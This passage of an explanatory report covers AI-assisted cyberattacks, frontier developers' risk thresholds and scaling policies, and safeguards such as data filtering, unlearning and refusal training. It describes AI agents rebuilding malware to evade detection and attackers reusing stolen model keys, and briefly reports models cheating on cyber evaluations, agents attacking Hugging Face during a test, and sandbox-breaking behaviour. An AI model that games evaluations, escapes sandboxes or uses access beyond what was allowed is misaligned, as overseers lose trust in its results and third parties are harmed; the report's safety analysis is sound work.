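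Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar does little to weaken the labour-cost argument, which is that AI makes the same attacks cheaper and therefore more common. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised an objection that is harder to answer. She wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. Hackers have long used software that scans networks and tries passwords automatically. If much of Claude's 80 to 90% consisted of starting such programs and reading their output, the model saved less skilled labour than the figure suggests. Klein's estimate of ten people is a better measure because it describes the labour the group would otherwise have needed, but it comes from a single investigator.

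Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built something in-house. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen. If she is right, the campaign was partly a demonstration, and is weaker evidence of how such groups normally work.

### Cheaper attacks in 2026

The September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and publishes indicators for several groups. By then, freely available attack frameworks reproduced much of the control software that had been the hard part of GTG-1002, and several of the groups used them. The effort needed to set up an operation had fallen, along with the effort per victim.

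ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate clients in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A successful attack on a supplier causes greater losses because one break-in exposes many organisations. But the collective had carried out large thefts before, so Anthropic's account is better evidence that AI sped up the work than that it made the thefts possible.

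The affiliates also stole companies' keys for paid AI models and used them to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim pays for the attacker's use of the model, and the requests appear to come from an honest customer, which makes the attacker harder to find and ban.

GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity matches public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole drone technology as well as over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority. The damage formula is of little use here because nobody can sensibly price a stolen military design, but the labour argument still applies. Normally, when a security product starts detecting a piece of malware, the attackers have to spend skilled time on a new version. This group used AI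 agents that noticed when the malware was detected and rebuilt it until it passed. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can write new detections.

In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described one of the group's methods, an attack on people using hotel wifi. That is some outside evidence that the campaign existed, but not of how much of it depended on AI.

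Individuals and smaller groups also targeted many organisations. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. GTG-1002 had a much lower success rate, breaking into only a handful of its 30 targets, but the difference isn't evidence that models improved, because a party's website is usually an easier target than a government agency. Another group, which targeted about fifty organisations, included two undergraduates in Hunan, China.

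If AI models find large numbers of unknown software flaws, they will raise attackers' chance of success as well as the number of attempts, because defenders can't install a fix for a flaw nobody has told them about. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. The Hunan group had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", and Anthropic agrees that none of them depended on an entirely new technique. Breaking in through a software flaw is an old method, but the summary is slightly too reassuring because it overlooks how much harder it is to defend against unknown flaws.

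People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. A person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so an attack's level of automation is a poor guide to its severity.

### 832 banned accounts

Dramatic cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 actions by these accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

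Most of the help came before an attack began. About 560 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. The agents that moved through victims' systems in the 2026 case studies were therefore far from typical, at least up to March of that year.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is consistent with a model partly substituting for skill, although the researchers had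 to judge skill largely from how people used Claude.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that attackers are moving towards riskier work, and the mix of activities shifted somewhat, as malware development became less common and searching for accounts inside a victim's network more common. But they acknowledge that Anthropic's detection also improved, which could have revealed more serious cases even if criminals' behaviour hadn't changed. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, a small part of all those banned. The sample can't support their further claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, though it can show what this group did with Claude.

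### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far a model would get without a skilled operator, which case studies rarely show. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates industrial equipment.

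AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports results for two of that spring's strongest models. A late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. No model, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, had completed Cooling Tower before, so a developer can't assume that a model's test results still hold after further training.

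AISI also has a set of shorter tasks, each rated by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, so the set had become too easy to measure its full ability. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a solved task doesn't always show the skill it was meant to test.

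Even a 30% success rate could be valuable to a criminal who can easily try again. If attempts were independent, five would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But attempts on a real network are seldom independent, because a failed one may set off an alarm and lead the victim to change passwords, disconnect machines and watch for further attacks.

AISI's ranges contain no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for triggering an alert. The ranges are also small, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the tests don't measure whether it could break in. On the other hand, AISI found that models were still improving when they reached its limit on how much text they could process per attempt, and an attacker could pay for more. The results are good evidence that the best models can carry out a long attack on a weakly protected network. How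 they would do against a bank with a competent security team is largely unknown, and AISI is adding active defences to its ranges to find out.

### From cases to scale

This evidence doesn't show how much cybercrime has grown because of AI. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so its reports omit criminals who use another company's model or run a downloaded one themselves. They also omit any misuse of Claude that Anthropic fails to notice. The true amount of misuse could be many times what Anthropic has found.

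Anthropic's published cases are the ones its investigators thought most notable and novel, according to the September 2026 report, so they are a poor guide to the typical attack. They are biased towards severe attacks, while the gaps in what Anthropic can see tend to make it undercount attacks. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

The more basic problem is that nobody knows what the same criminals would have achieved without a model. Researchers can randomly assign novices in a laboratory to work without AI, but they can't do the same with ransomware gangs. Anthropic's statements that a campaign would once have required a team are therefore expert judgements about what would have happened without AI. Prices and victim numbers might provide better indirect evidence. If skilled labour has become cheaper for criminals, ransomware kits and hired hackers should cost less,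 and groups of the same size should have more victims.

LeCun's suspicion about motives deserves some weight, since a company that favours regulation gains from showing that the danger is real. But reporting how criminals used its product also hurts a company's reputation, and a company that only wanted to look safe would publish less. A better reason for caution is that only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders can't check the most important claims, such as what share of the work Claude did. So far, there is strong evidence that criminals and spies use models in real attacks, reasonable evidence that this saves them labour, and weak evidence on the total damage.

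### What defenders gain

Any estimate of total damage also has to allow for defenders, who can use the same models. Attackers have abused Anthropic's models, but the company says it continues to release them because the abilities that help someone break into a network also help its owner find the weaknesses first. Anthropic's own investigators used Claude to analyze the data on GTG-1002.

Some results support the claim. In a two-week exercise, AISI's staff had leading models search a test copy of the institute's research platform for mistakes in its set-up. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In 2025 an AI tool from the start-up XBOW topped the leaderboards of companies that reward people for reporting flaws, according to CyberScoop.

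Defenders mainly affect the damage formula by lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attackers make ten times as many attempts and defenders cut the success rate to a tenth of what it was, the damage in the first example stays at $1 million. But defenders don't all improve at once. Suppose only half of all organisations adopt the new tools, and attackers direct all 10,000 attempts at the other half, where 1% still succeed. The damage is then $10 million, the same as if nobody had improved. A large software company may end up safer while a small clinic faces more risk than before.

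Defenders have some natural advantages, because they can read their own source code, test openly and fix a flaw before the product goes on sale. But attackers need only one flaw that somebody has missed or not yet fixed. In the 2026 cases, opportunistic criminals raced to attack systems whose owners had not yet installed a published fix, and most intrusions began with something equally ordinary, such as a stolen password. Finding more flaws does little for an organisation that is already behind on fixing the ones it knows about. Such an organisation might benefit more from a model that safely installs fixes or replaces leaked passwords.

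A developer can help defenders more than attackers by choosing whom to serve, but only if it can tell them apart. A request to find a flaw in a program is dual-use, meaning that it could serve either attack or defense. If a developer blocks all such requests, defenders lose the tool too, while attackers may find another model. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, but lets verified defensive professionals continue with much of the dual-use work.

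## How developers decide that a model needs stronger protection

Strict safeguards get in the way of honest customers, so developers reserve them for models that seem dangerous enough to need them. A developer usually sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

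### From a written threshold to a decision

The October 2024 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, archived by AGORA, describes the procedure in more detail than later versions do. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model also triggered a full test.

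Staff then worked out who might use the model to cause a catastrophe, what currently stops them, and which of those obstacles the model could remove. They tested a version without safety training, because a model that refuses every question in a virology exam scores zero even if it knows the answers, and someone could still get those answers by finding a jailbreak or stealing the weights.

The testers also had to give the model the tools, extra training and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could obtain, because a model tested without them can look weaker than it is. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, but it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

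Models keep improving after a test, so Anthropic also forecast how much the results might rise before the next test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses the same problem with alert thresholds, which are set low enough to warn the company before a model reaches the danger level. If a score of 80 on some test marked the danger level, and models gained about 10 points between rounds of testing, the alert would have to go off at 70 or lower.

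People make this decision, and it does not follow automatically from a score. At Anthropic, experts wrote a report on the evidence, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided. Before a release, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors.

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It then had to put the required safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones. Red teams also had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case before it makes a model that has reached one of its critical levels generally available. A safety case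 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a stated level.

### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for both biology and cyber. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and groups biology with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). The table gives OpenAI's definitions as of April 2025 and the other two companies' as of 2026.

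| Threshold | What the model can do | Whom it helps | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people make or obtain, and use, a non-novel weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare specialists needed to develop and use a novel weapon whose effects could match those of COVID-19 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
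| OpenAI, High, biology | Give meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat | Anyone with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without people | Experts, or no one in particular | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Not stated | Not stated |
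| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or run new kinds of attack from a general goal | No skilled operator needed | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Give enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated | No generative AI |

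The choice of baseline can determine whether a developer decides that a model needs stronger protection. Suppose each year's best model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the year before. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will never see an alarming increase, even though the chance rises by ten points over five years. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would show the whole increase.

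Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline for its thresholds. But when it later decides if the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

None of these thresholds is a number, and words such as "significantly" leave a lot of room for judgement. AI gave novices a clear advantage in the planning exercise but not in the laboratory trial, so people could reasonably place the models of mid-2025 above or below CB-1, depending on which study they trust.

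Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The 2024 version listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, but Anthropic dropped this in the 2026 rewrite without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. The company still tests its models' hacking ability and restricts it, but the policy does not specify which restrictions each level of ability requires.

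### Decisions without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of safeguards it had reserved for models that might cross its main biological threshold. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer say with confidence that the stronger protections were unnecessary, as it had for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Acting early also gave its staff time to test and refine the protections before a model definitely needed them.

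OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned in June that its models might soon pose a higher biological risk, and in July it gave a High rating to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, described the rating as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

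Cyber scores rose so quickly that by December 2025 OpenAI was preparing as though every new model could reach High. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated that programming model as High for cyber, again as a precaution. It was the first model launched with that rating.

The step to Critical took about seven months. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model Astra. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, still cited only preliminary evidence. On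 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at Critical, and two days later the company began releasing it to selected customers.

OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for models at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage before any customer has used it. OpenAI had just seen this risk in July, when its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

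These decisions all rest on precaution because many of the tests are no longer informative. In the post announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

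A developer can reasonably impose safeguards without proof that they are needed, because leaving out necessary safeguards could lead to a catastrophe, while unnecessary ones would deprive some biologists of useful answers. That loss still matters. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with looser safeguards.

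A developer that strengthens protection as a precaution also leaves open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that they had only a weak reason to act when Anthropic itself was unsure whether a model had crossed one.

### How CB-2 changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not those of CB-2, the company's higher biological threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

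That reasoning depends on a definition Anthropic had changed four months earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms and policies, the old CB-2 threshold covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since 26 May 2026, the threshold has required that a model be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said the new wording matched the threat better.

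Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Mythos 5. In the system card, Anthropic stated that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2. Under the old wording, that statement would have been a strong argument for placing the model above CB-2. The new definition does have a rationale, since a well-funded team can already hire ordinary experts, so a model adds most where it replaces people the team can't recruit. But outsiders have good reason to ask for a fuller explanation than "clarification" when a company makes a threshold harder to reach shortly before releasing a model that might have crossed it.

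The practical effect may have been small. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models, and it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses for models that do reach CB-2. The difference is bigger in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks developers of CB-2 models should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal its weights.

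### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic described its policy this way until February 2026. Under that policy, the company had to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

Version 3 removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends to the industry but will not commit to alone. For CB-1, Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Version 3 also introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger.

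Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others of the danger, politicians had become less interested in regulating AI, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. It cited a study in which RAND judged the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible". The policy also says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

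Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old promise. If crossing a threshold could force a company to stop work, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong incentive to say no. Precaution was feasible for Opus 4 because it meant adding classifiers and tightening security. Acting on mere suspicion would be much harder if it meant a long pause while competitors carried on.

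Critics were still angry. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund expect it to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

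The old promise was weaker than many people believed, however, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to do more under certain conditions, instead of starting from strong future safeguards that it could relax if its competitors did not keep up.

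Anthropic promises to delay a model if Anthropic has a clear lead or if its competitors can all show strong safety measures, but both promises apply only to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger either promise. Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

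Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3 but came to see it more positively. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would probably not keep, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. This is a fair defence of rewriting the policy. But the old promise let outsiders judge the company simply by checking whether it had released a model without the required safeguards. A Risk Report is more informative but gives them no comparable test.

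Even without the old promise, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models in late 2026, from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. It wanted to improve the protection of its weights and its standards for the model's behaviour first, and said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, so the episode does not show what it would do if it were losing customers to a less careful competitor.

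### Who checks the decision

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions at Anthropic, and Williams and Freund complain that the company is "grading its own homework". As a check on those decisions, at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. An outside firm also reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic must have outside experts review a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

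The company can also change the thresholds. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its policy and four updates to it, three of which altered a threshold. Revision can be reasonable, because developers wrote the early thresholds before they understood the threats well. Anthropic publishes each change and its board has to approve it, but these safeguards against self-serving changes all operate within the company.

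Competitors' safeguards further complicate the decision. Google DeepMind warns that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. If two companies with equally capable models each argue that the other's weak safeguards make its own release less harmful, both can relax their own safeguards without seeming to add much risk. Anthropic also allows this kind of argument, but requires the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role in a decision.

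### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties but have mostly let companies set their own thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer may change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain the change. The law covers, among other things, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers also have to report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks from using their models internally.

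Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out how they can do this, and developers that sign it send regulators a safety report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

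Anthropic addresses its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a commitment in the policy is therefore not necessarily illegal.

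## Removing dangerous knowledge and training models to refuse

A developer that expects a model to need stronger protection can start with the model itself. A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The developer can leave dangerous documents out of that collection, or try to remove dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. It can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model not to share it.

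### Leaving documents out

In data filtering, the developer uses software to flag documents on a dangerous subject, deletes them, and trains the model as usual on the rest. The model should then know little about the subject, so a jailbreak would reveal little. But the developer has to choose what to delete before it has a model to test, and correcting a bad choice requires more training.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the documents and some on a filtered collection. The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms, using a list that another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of the training documents passed. A classifier then checked whether the flagged documents were really about the dangerous subject, since a harmless health article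 may also mention pathogens. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list caught, or 8.4% of documents in the main part of training. In the final part, the team also tried a gentler version that used the classifier, and it deleted 5% of documents instead of 9.4%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than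 chance. The filtered models also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

These models were weak by commercial standards, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard test. The result is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but it is much less informative about whether a large model could infer the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

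O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The safeguard was still effective after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable texts. Getting the texts may be harder, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

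### A filtered model can still read

Customers of a paid service normally can't retrain the model, because they don't have its weights, but they can give it documents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. A model that can search the web might find such papers without the user's help.

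O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. Zhang and colleagues' study offers some support for this, since AI gave novices no clear advantage on the one set of tasks where they began with the key paper. But a person who finds a paper may not understand it, and a more capable model can explain it, connect it with others and help when something goes wrong. In a later post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution for openly released models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to remain effective as models improve.

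### Results from Anthropic and from 2026

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had a less striking result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing alone gives 25%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on tests of ordinary science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment could hardly have shown a large effect.

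Chen and colleagues found that a filter can fail even when its classifier does well in testing. Their top-scoring classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered model. The team suspects that its comparison of classifiers was misleading because AI had written the sample documents, which differed from real training data.

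A mostly harmless document can also contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

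The effect grew with the size of the model, because the unfiltered models learned medicine much faster as they got bigger. Two other teams found the same trend, one in language models with up to 5 billion weights. The other, Maiwald and colleagues, found it in models with up to 3 billion weights trained on protein sequences, excluding those of viruses. Leaving out the viral proteins made their largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect such proteins, but about as good with other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, however, and about $80 of computing was enough to reverse it.

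All these models are small, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They also found that even a small rise in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more data, but then the model loses more ordinary knowledge.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well filtering works in commercial models. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an openly released model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

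### Why software is harder to filter than virology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Specialised virology is a body of knowledge found in a fairly recognisable set of papers, and most customers never need it. A model can help with a tax return, a contract or a school biology lesson without having been trained on those papers.

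Hacking depends much more on knowledge that ordinary programmers use. Suppose a program fails to check whether a user has permission to open a file. A programmer has to notice the mistake to fix it, and an attacker who notices it can use it to get in. Both can learn to spot such mistakes from ordinary code, manuals and discussions of bugs. If a developer deleted all of these from the training data, the model could hardly program. Deleting only hacking guides would leave most of the skill in place.

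Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed cybersecurity knowledge from a model about as successfully as they removed virology knowledge. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they measured how well the model could predict the text of cybersecurity papers, and they left general programming code in its training data. A model might predict those papers poorly and still be able to find a flaw in a program.

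### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a finished model and two sets of text, one on the dangerous subject and one on ordinary subjects. The developer trains the model a little further, changing its weights so that it handles the first set badly and the second as well as before. RMU, a leading method, pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern. Circuit breaking, a related method, steers that activity away from its original pattern.

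Unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than erase it, although the resulting model often appears to contain as little dangerous knowledge as a filtered one. On O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking even reduced dangerous knowledge more than filtering did. Rathi and Radford compared how much medical text their largest models needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model with the strictest word-level filtering needed 13 times as much as the model that had gone through RMU, though the one with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Further training for an innocent purpose can also undo circuit breaking.

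This matters less while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. It becomes a problem if someone steals the weights, or if the developer sells fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that developers might offer fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts.

Circuit breaking also helps with the main weakness of filtering. In the test with paper summaries, models trained with it failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining the two methods, although no combination withstood every attack they tried. For a model sold as a service, unlearning may therefore be more useful as an addition to filtering than as a cheap replacement for it.

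### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests without removing its knowledge. The developer first shows the model sample requests with good responses, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. The model then writes its own responses, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. People have repeatedly found ways around refusal training when it was the only safeguard.

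Even without a deliberate attack, a model trained to refuse can misjudge what to refuse, because a single request often doesn't reveal what the person wants to do. Someone who asks how car thieves usually work may be a thief, a worried owner or a novelist. Adding a reason proves little, because a thief can claim to be writing a novel.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, compares two requests for the same hazardous technical information. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. It had learned to judge the request rather than the danger of the answer. A developer could make such a model refuse all questions about virology, but it would then also refuse to help students and vaccine researchers.

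With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed what it rewards in training. The model can answer fully, give only general information that stays within the safety rules, or decline and suggest a safer alternative. For illegal activity, the test is now whether the answer would meaningfully help someone cause harm. The model may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods but not detailed instructions, and it should refuse even the overview if the user openly states a harmful aim.

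During training, each response gets a score between 0 and 1 for safety and another for helpfulness:

reward = helpfulness × safety

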